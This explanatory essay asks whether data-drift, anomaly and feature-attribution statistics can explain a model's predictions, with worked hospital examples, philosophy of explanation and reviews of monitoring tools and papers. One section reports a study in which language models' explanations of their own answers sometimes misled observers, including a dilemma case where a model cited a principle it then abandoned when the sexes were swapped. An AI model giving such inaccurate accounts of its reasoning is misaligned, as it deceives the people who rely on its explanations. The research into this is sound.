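# Can drift and anomaly statistics explain why a model made a prediction?

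## What would a statistic have to show to explain a prediction?

A machine-learning model is a function that a computer fits to past examples, called the training data, so that it gives useful outputs for new inputs. A hospital might fit one to the records of several thousand pneumonia patients. Each record holds some features (age, temperature, blood oxygen, a history of asthma) and whether the patient lived. The model takes a new patient's features and returns a risk of death. Once the hospital deploys the model, meaning that staff use it on arriving patients, its quality becomes hard to judge, because the new patients may differ from the old ones and the outcomes that would reveal a bad estimate arrive weeks late or never. Monitoring software therefore computes statistics on the available data, mostly the inputs, and engineers, doctors and auditors often read those statistics as reasons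 for the model's predictions.

One such statistic is the shift score, which measures how much a feature's distribution in use differs from its distribution in a reference set, usually the training data. A crude version divides the difference between the two averages by the reference standard deviation. If the training patients' average age was 58, with a standard deviation of 16, and this month's patients average 66, then age has a shift score of 0.5. Dashboards rank features by scores of this kind, but the top-ranked feature is not necessarily the cause of a bad prediction.

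An anomaly score measures how unusual a single input is compared with reference data. An anomaly attribution divides that score among the input's features. Suppose a nurse types a temperature of 98.6 into a column that holds degrees Celsius. A detector gives the record a high anomaly score, and the attribution assigns nearly all of it to temperature. The detector is often separate software, in which case the risk model plays no part in calculating the score or the attribution.

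Other tools return the nearest training examples, the past cases most similar to the input under a chosen measure. For a 71-year-old woman with asthma and low blood oxygen, such a tool might list the five most similar past patients and show that four of them survived. The measure can compare raw records or activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally while it processes an input. If it compares activations, the list of neighbours depends on the network as well as on the data.

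### Four questions behind one "why"

The pneumonia model has a real counterpart. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Camburu, 2020) describes neural networks that were much better than traditional methods at predicting which pneumonia patients would fare badly. In the training data, however, patients with a history of asthma died less often, because doctors gave these higher-risk patients faster and closer attention. A model that relied on this pattern would rate asthmatic patients as low risk, and a hospital that acted on that rating might send them home.

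Someone who asks why such a prediction went wrong could be asking any of four things, and each calls for different evidence.

| Question | Evidence that bears on it | In the pneumonia case |
|---|---|---|
| Has the input changed? | Reference data and current inputs | No: the training data held many asthmatic patients |
| Is the output wrong? | The true outcome, or a good substitute for it | Yes, if the patient would die without urgent care |
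| What in the model produced the output? | The model's response when someone changes its inputs or its internals | A learned link from asthma to lower risk |
| What in the world or the data made that output wrong? | Knowledge of how the data came about | Faster treatment of asthmatic patients in the past |

All three monitoring outputs could look reassuring here. The asthma rate has not shifted, the patient's record is ordinary, and her nearest training examples are asthmatic patients who survived, so they seem to support the mistaken prediction. Conversely, the model can still be right about a record unlike anything in its training data.

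Let x be the features and y the correct answer. Under covariate shift, the distribution P(x) changes but P(y | x), the relation between features and answer, stays the same. For example, more of the patients may be older, but a 70-year-old with given readings has the same risk as before. Under concept shift, P(y | x) changes, whether or not P(x) does, as when a new drug halves deaths among patients with identical records. A model can stay accurate under covariate shift if it learned the relation well in the region where inputs now fall. Concept shift can make its predictions badly wrong even when every input resembles the training data. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one drawn from a different distribution than the training data, and the model may still handle it correctly.

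The usual measure of how well a statistic separates wrong outputs from right ones is AUROC, the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For example, suppose two wrong predictions have anomaly scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three right ones have scores of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The wrong prediction scores higher in five of the six possible wrong-right pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Interpreting an AUROC requires knowing what counted as positive, because a detector might separate OOD inputs from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.95 but separate wrong answers from right ones barely better than chance.

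### Credit among features, and the inside of a network

The question of what in the model produced an output has its own family of statistics. A feature attribution divides a model's output among its input features, and the commonest way of dividing is the Shapley value, a feature's average marginal contribution over all orders in which features can be added. For a set N of n features, and a function v(S) that gives the model's average output when only the features in S are known, feature i receives

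$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr)$$

Two features can be added in only two orders. Suppose the model's average risk over all patients is 10%. Knowing only that a patient is 70 moves it to 18%, knowing only that she has asthma moves it to 6%, and knowing both moves it to 12%. Age adds 8 points if it comes first and 6 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 7. Asthma subtracts 4 points if it comes first and 6 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is −5. The two values sum to 2, the difference in points between this patient's 12% and the 10% average.

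The −5 is a true statement about the model, but a doctor who took it for a statement about asthma would be badly misled. The formula also works for any v. If v is an anomaly score instead of the model's output, the same arithmetic divides up that score, and the results look just as precise but don't describe the model's output.

Below the level of features, researchers can study a network's activations with a probe. A probe is a small model, often a linear one, trained to read some property from the activations, such as whether the patient has asthma. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. To find out whether it does, the researcher performs an intervention, setting a feature or an internal variable to a chosen value and observing what the model then does. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of which internal computations produce a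 network's behaviour, and researchers in the field use interventions to test their explanations. Networks suit such experiments unusually well because, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, researchers can read every value exactly, repeat every run perfectly and intervene at any point.

### Dependence on the model

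The first requirement is that the statistic depend on the model that made the prediction. If the hospital's risk model and another model trained on the same records by a different method disagree about a patient, a statistic that is the same for both can't explain the disagreement. The shift score for age doesn't meet this requirement because it is calculated only from two sets of ages. Neither does an anomaly score from a separate detector, nor do nearest training examples chosen by comparing raw records. Versions of these statistics calculated from the model's activations or outputs do meet it.

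An explanation can pass this test by matching the model closely and still match the real outcomes less well. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear model to imitate the network. The imitation had an R² (the share of variance a model accounts for) of 0.92 against the network's outputs but only 0.67 against the true costs. Against the true costs, the network scored 0.87 and a linear model trained directly on the data scored 0.78. If the network had learned the true relation exactly, its best linear imitation would be the same as the best linear fit to the data, so the drop from 0.78 to 0.67 suggests errors in the network or in how the imitation was fitted.

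Eshbaugh's housing experiment is more directly relevant to monitoring. He trained a network on Californian homes from the middle 80% of the income range, then tested it on that range and on the top tenth. The linear imitation fitted the network about equally well in both groups, with an R² near 0.65. But the network's typical error rose from 0.52 to 0.93, and in the top tenth the imitation was more accurate than the network. The evidence comes from small networks and one kind of imitation, but it shows that an explanation can stay equally faithful to a model while the model's predictions get much worse.

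Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if its outputs match the network's. They also ask for explanatory faithfulness, which is the extent to which the explanation's intermediate steps match the network's activations layer by layer. This standard is demanding, and it presupposes that what a network has learned is simple enough for people to follow, which they state as a conjecture.

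### Salmon's case for statistical relevance

A statistic can depend on the model and still only correlate with its errors, which may not be enough to explain them. Wesley Salmon, an American philosopher of science, made an influential argument that statistical relevance can explain, but later abandoned that view.

In *Statistical Explanation*, Salmon (1971) argued against Carl Hempel's view that to explain an event is to give an argument showing that it was to be expected. Salmon's counterexample explains a man's recovery from a cold within a week by saying that he took vitamin C and that almost all colds clear up within a week of taking it. This argument satisfies Hempel's conditions but explains nothing, since colds clear up within a week anyway. Salmon thought it lacked statistical relevance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* defines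 an attribute C as statistically relevant to B within a population A if and only if P(B | A and C) differs from P(B | A).

An explanation on this account has three parts: the base rate of the outcome, a division of the population into groups within which no further attribute changes the rate, and the group the case belongs to. For quick recovery from a streptococcus infection, the groups might be patients who took penicillin for a non-resistant strain, and everyone else. The outcome does not have to be probable. A soldier's distance from a bomb test can explain his leukaemia even though very few soldiers at that distance fell ill.

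Much error analysis of models takes this form, listing the features that raise or lower the error rate, splitting the inputs by those features and reporting which group an input fell into. If Salmon's early view were right, a shift or anomaly score that predicted errors well would be part of the explanation of those errors.

In a standard example, a sudden drop in a barometer's reading raises the probability of a storm, yet nobody thinks the drop explains the storm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wesley Salmon* describes how Salmon used a test called screening off to distinguish raising an event's probability from explaining it. Let S be the storm, B the drop in the barometer's reading and A the fall in atmospheric pressure. Then P(S | B) is greater than P(S), but P(S | A and B) equals P(S | A), so once the pressure is known, the barometer reading doesn't change the probability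 of a storm. For some years Salmon hoped that screening off, together with a principle about common causes, would be enough to support an account of causal explanation.

Statistical relevance is not enough to explain a prediction, partly because different causal arrangements can produce the same pattern of relevance. Suppose the distributions of two features, A and B, have shifted, and the model has made a run of errors, C. The shift in A may have caused the shift in B, which then caused the errors, or the shift in B may have caused both the shift in A and the errors. Either way, A and C are correlated, and the correlation vanishes once B is held fixed. Repairing A at its source would fix the errors only in the first case, and the team cannot tell from the pattern of relevance which case it is facing.

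By 1978 Salmon had changed his mind. "I no longer believe that the assemblage of relevant factors provides a complete explanation", he wrote (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). In *Why Ask, "Why?"?* (1978), he argued that regularities without a known cause "cry out to be explained". For example, mariners knew long before Newton that the tides follow the moon, but they rightly believed that they did not understand the tides. On this view, as Woodward describes it in *The Causal Mechanical Model of Explanation*, statistics are evidence for claims about causal connections, and only the causal claims have explanatory force. Salmon later held, in *The Fourth Decade (1978-87)*, that explanations reveal the mechanisms, causal or other, that produce the facts.

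His account of causes as physical processes that can carry a mark from one place to another fits colliding billiard balls better than software. *Discussion* (1995), a reply in a philosophy journal, raised a similar objection to this account. It argued that the network of processes and interactions is not enough to define explanatory relevance.

### What would have happened otherwise

James Woodward's interventionist account provides a test that anyone with access to a model can apply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* states that C causes E if and only if some possible intervention on C would change E or its probability distribution. The intervention must affect E only through C. An explanation then answers questions about how E would have differed if C had been different. The charge on a wire and the wire's shape help explain the electric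 field around it because changing them changes the field, whereas changing the wire's colour doesn't. Similarly, a barometer's reading doesn't explain a storm, because pushing the needle down by hand doesn't cause one.

To apply the test to the pneumonia model, we can change the asthma entry in a patient's record from yes to no, leave everything else the same, and run the model again. If the predicted risk goes up, the asthma entry was lowering it, and that explanation of the output is correct. But the result doesn't show how asthma affects the patient's actual risk. To explain why the output was wrong, we need to consider a different intervention, on the treatment that past patients received. If asthmatic patients had waited as long for treatment as everyone else, the misleading pattern would not have entered the data.

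A shift score is a poor explanation of a model's prediction for one patient. A fixed model computes its output from that patient's record alone, so the ages of the other people who came in that month don't affect it. The month's overall accuracy does depend on who came in, so a shift in age might well help to explain it.

Explanations of this kind also hold only within a certain range. A claim about how a feature affects a model's output may be true near one input but false further away, just as Hooke's law stops describing a spring accurately when it is stretched too far.

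Critics have objected that Woodward's condition always favours the most detailed account, since more detail answers more questions about what would have happened. Researchers who have trained a neural network, for example, have all its weights and can compute the result of any change, but they still do not understand how it works, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi stress. So at least one requirement for an explanation has to refer to the person who receives it.

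### Whether an observer predicts the model better

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects what produced the model's output. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that someone who has read a faithful explanation should be better at guessing the model's answers to similar inputs. The paper applies this principle to the explanations that language models write for their own answers.

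A model reads, say, a short description of a patient, answers whether the patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, sees the description, the answer and a neighbouring case, and guesses what the first model will answer there, once without the explanation and once with it. The neighbouring cases came from real datasets and differed from the original in at most two features. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

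$$\text{gain}=\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}$$

If the predictor is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the gain is 0.10/0.30, or one third. Across 18 models, 7,000 pairs of cases and five predictors, Mayne and colleagues found gains between 11% and 36.5%. The average was lowest on moral dilemmas, at 6%, and highest on diabetes cases, at about 43%.

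Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong guess. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, citing a principle against taking active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it swerved and killed the men despite that principle.

An explanation may do well on this test without depending much on the particular model. Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, and for the Claude 4.5 family it went from 30.2% to 28.0%. The drop was consistent across all five families, and the researchers take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But an outsider with no access to the model's internals could still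 supply most of the predictive help, which is a reason to keep the requirements together. The score is also an average, and Mayne and colleagues warn that it may not give enough assurance where the worst case matters.

In this set-up, the explanation could be a shift score, an attribution or a list of neighbours instead of prose. The run without the explanation is the valuable part of the design because it keeps researchers from crediting a plausible statistic with what the observer would have guessed anyway.

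### What the statistics have in their favour

After Salmon's retreat, statistical relevance is still useful as evidence, and monitoring statistics provide that evidence under conditions where little else works. They take little computation. The shift score for age needs only two columns of numbers and a division. They need no labels, so a hospital can compute them on the day patients arrive, long before it learns who died. Many also need no access to the model, so a hospital can use them even if it bought its model from a supplier and sees only the outputs.

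Drift and anomaly statistics are most useful when a data source breaks. Suppose a software update switches the temperature column from Celsius to Fahrenheit, so that a healthy patient's reading jumps from 37 to 98.6. The shift score for temperature rises sharply while the others stay the same, and an engineer knows within minutes which column to inspect. She converts the readings back and runs the model again on the same patients. This is an intervention in Woodward's sense, and if the strange risk estimates disappear, she can correctly say that the change of units produced them. She used the score to find the column, but the explanation came from the second run. If the patients had simply been older that month, the score for age could have risen just as much, even though nothing needed repair and the model's estimates were as good as ever.

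## What does a per-feature shift score measure, and what does it miss?

Makers of monitoring software often describe a shift score as if it could explain a fault as well as locate it. Evidently AI's guide *What is data drift in ML* advises that when a model gets worse, teams check which features have shifted most, because this "helps explain and locate the reasons for model quality drops". The *Data Drift* page from Fiddler, another vendor, describes a table headed "Root Cause Analysis", which lists each feature's impact (its average contribution to the model's predictions on baseline data), its drift, and the product of the two. Fiddler says that the higher this product is, the more the feature is likely to have contributed to a change in the model's outputs. The page also recommends drift as a "great proxy metric for performance decline" when labels arrive late.

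DataRobot's *Data Drift tab* describes a chart that plots each feature's drift against its importance to the model. The chart marks important features in red, with the advice "Investigate immediately", when their drift exceeds a threshold (0.15 by default). Google and Amazon sell tools that track changes in feature attributions. According to Google Cloud's *Monitor feature attribution skew and drift*, a change in an important feature's attribution is often a sign that the feature has changed in a way that can affect the model's accuracy.

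Vendors offer these proxies because true outcomes arrive late, and Google Cloud reports that Google's engineers rely on distribution and attribution monitoring in the meantime. The documentation also includes sensible cautions. Fiddler describes multiplying a feature's impact by its drift as a heuristic, and Evidently notes that a fraud model should flag more transactions when fraud increases. But a proxy for lost accuracy explains less than a root cause does, and the arithmetic behind the scores shows how much less.

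### How the scores compare old data with new

The population stability index (PSI), long used in credit scoring, sorts a feature's values into bins and compares each bin's share of the reference data, p, with its share of the new data, q:

$$\text{PSI}=\sum_{i}(q_i-p_i)\,\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

The total is 0 when the shares are identical, and any difference raises it, because the two factors in each term always have the same sign. If new values land in a bin that was empty in the reference data, the logarithm is infinite, so Fiddler adds one to every bin's count.

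The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic needs no bins. If F(x) is the share of values at or below x, the statistic is the largest gap between the old and new versions of that curve:

$$D=\max_x\,\bigl|F_{\text{new}}(x)-F_{\text{ref}}(x)\bigr|$$

If 40% of the training patients were 60 or younger and only 25% of this month's patients are, then D, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, is at least 0.15. The KS test converts D and the two sample sizes into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if both samples came from the same distribution. The Evidently library uses "drift score" for both p-values and distances like PSI, so a drift score of 0.01 can mean strong evidence of a shift if it is a p-value, or hardly any shift if it is a PSI.

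Neither PSI nor D measures how far the values have moved. Suppose the bins for body temperature each hold a tenth of the reference patients, and 5% of patients move out of the lowest bin. Each statistic has the same value whether those patients now fall in the next bin up or in the highest one.

The score also depends on the reference data. When the original training data is unavailable, Google's tool compares new inputs with earlier production data, according to Google Cloud's *Introduction to Model Monitoring*. A feature that drifts slightly further from the training data each month could then get a low score every month.

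Another method compares all the features together. An analyst labels each training record "old" and each recent record "new", then trains a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier's AUROC on held-out records is near 0.5, it can't distinguish the two sets. If the AUROC is much higher, the analyst looks at which features the classifier relied on.

Maggio (2021) demonstrated this in *Why is my data drifting?* using Adult, a standard set of US census records used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. She corrupted a quarter of the new records by overwriting four of their features with constants, and trained a random forest to distinguish old records from new ones. The forest's built-in importance measure and its Shapley values ranked the features differently. The Shapley values put three of the four corrupted features at the top, which is useful for finding a data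 fault.

These Shapley values explain why the old-versus-new classifier labels a record as new. The income model is not used to calculate them. Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2023) develop the same idea for many kinds of explanation in *Model based Explanations of Concept Drift*. They train a classifier to predict whether a record came before or after the change, then explain that classifier. They accurately describe the result as an explanation of the drift.

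### One set of scores, two failing models

Like the crude shift score for age, PSI and D use two columns of data and nothing from the model. Suppose a hospital's model predicts whether patients will recover. The hospital records two independent binary features, which entrance a patient used (A) and whether the patient has a certain chronic illness (B). The model ignores A, and its errors don't depend on A. It is wrong 10% of the time when B is 0 and 30% of the time when B is 1.

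Then the hospital moves its car park, and the split on A goes from 50/50 to 20/80. The split on B goes from 50/50 to 45/55. Meanwhile a new treatment changes the outcomes of patients with the chronic illness, so the correct answers change and the model's error rate for them rises to 50%. For A, the index is

$$(0.2-0.5)\ln\frac{0.2}{0.5}+(0.8-0.5)\ln\frac{0.8}{0.5}\approx 0.275+0.141=0.416$$

and the same sum for B gives about 0.010. The total error was 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 30% = 20%, and it is now 0.45 × 10% + 0.55 × 50% = 32%.

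| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients with value 1 | 50% → 80% | 50% → 55% |
| PSI | 0.416 | 0.010 |
| KS statistic D | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Weight in a logistic old-versus-new classifier | 1.39 | 0.20 |
| Error rate when the value is 0 | 20% → 32% | 10% → 10% |
| Error rate when the value is 1 | 20% → 32% | 30% → 50% |

Every shift score is much higher for A than for B, and A's PSI is about 41 times B's. But the model would have got just as much worse if the car park had not moved. Without the new treatment, all six scores would be the same, but the error rate would barely have risen.

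Suppose the hospital runs another model on the same two features to predict whether a patient will stay longer than a week. It is wrong 5% of the time when A is 0 and 35% of the time when A is 1, and nothing has changed about how long patients stay. Its error rate also starts at 20%, and it rises to 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 35% = 29%. The shift in A caused this increase, so a team that first investigated the feature with the highest shift score would be right. The two models failed for different reasons, but their shift scores are identical because the scores are computed from the same input data.

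Fiddler and DataRobot both account for the model by combining drift with feature importance, which partly removes the false lead in the recovery model. A has zero importance, so Fiddler's product of drift and importance is also zero, and B ranks first with a very small positive value. DataRobot's chart classes A as an unimportant feature with high drift, and gives it a yellow light and the advice to monitor it closely. It classes B as an important feature with minimal drift, and gives it a green light and "No action needed". Both tools use importances from the baseline data, so their displays would look the same if the correct answers for B had not changed.

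Shift scores do find the right feature when the model was always weak on some group and that group grows. In Evidently's example, a retailer's demand model was trained on few online sales and forecasts them poorly. After a campaign for the retailer's app, online sales surge and the forecasts get worse, even though customers in each channel behave as before. The sales channel would have a high shift score and would also be a good explanation for the worse forecasts. But the score alone doesn't distinguish this case from the hospital's entrance. *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024) argues that current monitoring can't explain why a particular model's performance fell. Dividing the recovery model's 12-point rise among its causes requires further methods and, because correct answers changed, some labels.

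### Shifts that single columns hide or duplicate

Scoring one feature at a time can also miss a change in the inputs. In *Analysis of Drifting Features*, Hinder, Jakob and Hammer (2020) describe two clusters of points at opposite corners of a square that later move to the other two corners. In a hospital, for example, half the training patients might be old and diabetic and the other half young and healthy, while half the new patients are old and healthy and the other half young and diabetic. Half the patients are still old and half are still diabetic, so PSI and D are zero for both features, even though no new patient has a combination of age and diabetes status that appears in the training data.

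A classifier trained to tell old patients from new ones can detect this if it can combine features. A decision tree could do it in two splits, but a plain logistic regression can't, because neither feature alone separates the two groups.

The opposite problem is a single change that raises several scores. Heating a closed cylinder of gas shifts both temperature and pressure, and a ranking by PSI might put either first. Hinder and colleagues propose separating the features that induce drift from those that only follow it. A set of features induces the drift if, given their values, the distribution of all the other features does not change over time. The analyst looks for the smallest such set.

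This helps decide which of two shifted features is worth repairing, a question that correlation alone left open in Salmon's account of explanation. But it still uses only the data. If the gauges are exact, pressure and temperature each determine the other, so either could account for the other. Hinder and colleagues restrict their analysis to cases with a unique answer. In ambiguous cases, someone has to know what caused the change, such as a burner heating the cylinder.

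### Why alarms go off when nothing has changed

A dashboard that tests many features every day will produce false alarms by chance. A test at the usual 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so if 14 independent features haven't shifted, the chance that at least one of them triggers an alarm is

$$1-0.95^{14}\approx 0.51$$

or about 15 days in a month of 30. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each feature then has to reach a p-value below about 0.0036, which brings the daily false-alarm rate back to roughly 5% but lets more small shifts through.

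Small batches can also raise PSI when nothing has changed, because the shares in a small sample differ from the reference shares by chance. With no shift, k well-filled bins, n new records and a much larger reference set, the average PSI is about (k − 1)/n. For ten bins and 50 records, that is 0.18, close to the common alarm threshold of 0.2. Nearly empty bins can push it higher.

In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) measured false alarms for five detectors on the Adult data, which has 14 features. The detectors were PSI, KS, an old-versus-new classifier, and two tests that compare the joint distribution of all the features, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) and least-squares density difference (LSDD). He simulated 30 days of monitoring by drawing each day's batch at random from the reference distribution, so every alarm was false. He varied the batch size from 50 to 500 and repeated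 each run with five random seeds. To test whether the detectors caught real shifts, he added 5 to 20 years to everyone's age, phasing the change in over ten days.

| Detector | False-alarm days out of 30, batches of 50 | Batches of 100 | Batches of 200 | Batches of 500 | Days with an alarm, 5-year shift | Days with an alarm, 20-year shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 30.0 | 29.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 40% | 84% |
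| KS | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 30% | 90% |
| LSDD | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 8% | 74% |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0% | 0% |
| Old-versus-new classifier | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0% | 46% |

With 50 records a day, PSI raised a false alarm every day. With 150 it raised one on 12 days, and with 300 or more it raised none. A small clinic that used the usual threshold of 0.2 would learn nothing from its alarms. MMD raised no false alarms at any of these sizes, but it also missed a 20-year shift in everyone's age.

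The PSI result fits the arithmetic and is probably reliable. The low rates for KS are harder to interpret. At the 5% level, a single test should give false alarms on 1.5 days out of 30, and 14 separate tests on about 15, yet Singh recorded at most 0.4. He doesn't state how he combined the features into one daily alarm, but the rule must have been stricter than "any feature below 0.05", so a dashboard that checks each feature separately should produce many more false alarms. Singh also writes that the Bonferroni correction cut false alarms substantially, but the counts in his detailed results are identical with and without it at every batch size. The experiment included no predictive model, so a correct detection shows that the ages changed, but not whether any prediction got worse.

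With large batches, by contrast, a test can flag shifts that may make no practical difference to the model. For a continuous feature and two samples of equal size, a KS test at the 5% level flags a gap D once each sample has about 2(1.36/D)² records, so a gap of one percentage point is significant with about 37,000 records in each. For this reason, Evidently AI recommends distances such as PSI for large datasets. It also suggests limiting alerts to the model's most important features.

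### Monitoring the attributions instead

A natural reply to all this is to monitor what the model does with its features. Amazon's tool compares the ranking of features by average attribution in the training data with their ranking in live data. AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production* gives the example of a college admissions model whose training attributions are 0.70 for test scores, 0.50 for grades and 0.05 for class rank. In live data the order reverses. The tool adds up the training attributions in their live order, giving less weight to lower positions, and divides by the best possible sum:

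$$\frac{0.05/\log_2 2+0.50/\log_2 3+0.70/\log_2 4}{0.70/\log_2 2+0.50/\log_2 3+0.05/\log_2 4}\approx 0.69$$

Any result below 0.90 triggers an alert. The formula uses only the order of the live attributions, so if all three fell to a tenth of their former size, the score would still be a perfect 1. AWS closed the monitoring service to new customers on 30 July 2026, though existing customers can still use it.

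Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2025) developed a more sensitive version in *Explanation Shift*. They calculate the Shapley values of a model's predictions for held-out records and for new records, which gives each record a row of attributions, one per feature. Then they train a classifier to tell the held-out rows from the new ones. An AUROC near 0.5 means the model is using its features much as before. If the AUROC is clearly higher, the classifier's weights show which features' contributions have changed.

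Unlike PSI and KS, this method depends on the model. A feature that the model doesn't use has a Shapley value of zero on every record, however much it shifts. Mougan and colleagues confirmed this by adding 1 to every value of an irrelevant feature, which clearly changed the inputs but not the attributions or the predictions.

The method can also detect changes that don't show up in any single column. Mougan and colleagues trained gradient-boosted trees, a model built from many small decision trees, to predict the product of two independent features. They then drew 50,000 new records in which the features had a correlation of 0.2. KS tests on the raw features detected no shift (p-values of 0.33 and 0.60), but the same tests on the attributions gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁷. The model had learned to use the features together, so each feature's contribution depended on the other's value. In a linear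 model with attributions measured against fixed training averages, each contribution depends on only one feature, so the same change would not alter the distribution of any feature's attributions.

In a related experiment, they raised the correlation gradually and measured how closely each detector's output followed it. The attributions followed it best, at 0.99. A distance between old and new predictions reached 0.97, and KS on the inputs only 0.01. An old-versus-new classifier on the raw inputs reached 0.18, but the comparison may have been unfair. If that classifier was a logistic regression, like the one on the attributions, it could not detect a change in correlation that left every input's average the same.

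On real data, the advantage in detection was much smaller. Mougan and colleagues trained income models on white Americans, without ethnicity as a feature, and then mixed in a growing share of people from an ethnic group absent from the training data. Their detector's output had a correlation of 0.98 with the new group's share. KS on the raw inputs, which requires neither a model nor Shapley values, had a correlation of 0.99 with it.

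Attributions add information about the particular model. With the same detector and the same new group, the AUROC ranged from 0.56 for a decision tree to 0.62 for gradient-boosted trees, and the shift had no effect on trees only one or two levels deep. The features behind a shift also depend on the model's task. For an income model trained on 2014 data from California and applied to 2018 data from Puerto Rico, the attributions for place of birth changed most. In an earlier version of the paper, Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023) tested the same shift on a model that predicts whether someone's commute takes more than 20 minutes, and the attributions for citizenship changed most. A shift score for the raw features would have ranked them the same way for both models.

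Even so, the method can't detect concept shift. A model's attributions for a record depend on the model, the record and the reference data, but not on the correct answer. If only the correct answers change and the inputs keep their distribution, the attributions keep theirs too, however wrong the model becomes. In the hospital's recovery model, the attribution for A is zero on every record, so A no longer gives a false lead. But the attribution for B takes two values, one for each value of B, and their shares move from 50/50 to 45/55. Its PSI is 0.010, the same as for the raw feature, and would be 0.010 even without the new treatment.

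Mougan and colleagues came to this view over several versions of the paper. The original, *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Kasneci and colleagues, 2022), reported that Shapley values could detect a changed relation between inputs and labels even if the distribution of each stayed the same. The experiment compared the attributions of two models, one trained on the old labels and the other on the new. The attributions did differ, but training the second model requires labels for the new data. In the 2023 version, they state that the method can't detect concept shift or predict a loss of accuracy without labels, and the 2025 version includes a worked example of this failure.

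A hospital that had those labels could count the recovery model's errors directly, and it wouldn't need many labels to do so. Among 100 recent patients with the chronic illness, chance would move the error rate by about 5 percentage points either way, so a rise from 30% to 50% would be easy to detect.

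## Can a fall in accuracy be traced to the features that shifted?

The hospital's recovery model was wrong about 20% of patients before the car park moved and 32% afterwards. Performance attribution divides such a change in accuracy or loss among the shifts that may have caused it. This 12-point rise has three candidate causes: more patients used the second entrance (A), slightly more had the chronic illness (B), and a new treatment changed the relation between the illness and recovery.

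The shift in A alone would have left the error rate at 20%, because the model's errors don't depend on A. The shift in B alone would have raised it to 0.45 × 10% + 0.55 × 30% = 21%, and the new treatment alone would have raised it to 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 50% = 30%. These effects of 0, 1 and 10 points sum to 11, but the error rate rose by 12. The remaining point arises because the share of ill patients grew and the model also became worse at predicting for them. Whether B or the treatment gets that point depends on which change we count first, and the Shapley value splits it by averaging over the possible orders.

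| Order of the changes | Points for A | Points for B | Points for the changed relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| B before the treatment | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| Treatment before B | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0 | 1.5 | 10.5 |

The calculation assigns none of the rise to A, although A's PSI was about 41 times B's. For the hospital's other model, whose errors depend only on A, the same calculation assigns all 9 points of the rise to A. The two models had identical shift scores, but the calculation also uses each model's error rate in each group. One of those rates, the 50% among recent patients with the illness, can only be measured from recent outcomes.

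### A causal graph and reweighted records

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, turned this kind of calculation into a general method. The analyst first draws a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly influences. The graph splits the joint distribution into one piece per variable, given that variable's direct causes (its "parents"):

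$$P(v_1,\dots,v_n)=\prod_i P(v_i\mid \text{parents}(v_i))$$

Each piece is a mechanism that could change while the others stay the same. The method gives each mechanism a Shapley value, where a set's value is the change in average loss if only the mechanisms in that set took their new form.

No hospital has data in which only one of these changes occurred, so the method simulates such data by importance weighting, which counts some old records more heavily than others. To simulate the shift in B alone, the method counts each ill patient in the old data 0.55/0.50 = 1.1 times and every other patient 0.45/0.50 = 0.9 times. The weighted error rate is 21%, as before. To simulate the new treatment alone, the method counts each ill patient the model got wrong 50/30 times and each ill patient the model got right 50/70 times, because the share of ill patients the model got wrong rose from 30% to 50%.

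With many features, nobody can read these ratios off a table. Zhang and colleagues estimate them with old-versus-new classifiers, the same device that other researchers used to describe drift. For a variable x with parents pa, the weight is

$$w=\frac{P(\text{new}\mid x,pa)}{P(\text{old}\mid x,pa)}\cdot\frac{P(\text{old}\mid pa)}{P(\text{new}\mid pa)}$$

where the second factor removes any shift that the parents already account for. To weight the mechanism behind the outcome, a classifier has to see outcomes from both periods, so the method needs labels for the new data as well as the old.

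It also needs the right graph, which data alone generally can't determine. Suppose an epidemic raises the share of patients with flu from 10% to 30%, while 90% of flu patients and 10% of other patients have a fever both before and after. If the arrow runs from flu to fever, the only mechanism that has changed is how common flu is. Statisticians call this pattern label shift, where P(y) changes and P(x | y) doesn't (here y is flu and x is fever). If the analyst draws the arrow from fever to flu, two mechanisms have changed, because the share of patients with a fever has risen from 18% to 34% and the chance that a feverish patient has flu has risen from 50% to 79%. If a model still gives each patient the chance of flu that was right before the epidemic, its average loss rises by the same amount under either graph, but an analyst using the second would attribute part of that rise to a changed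 relation between fever and flu.

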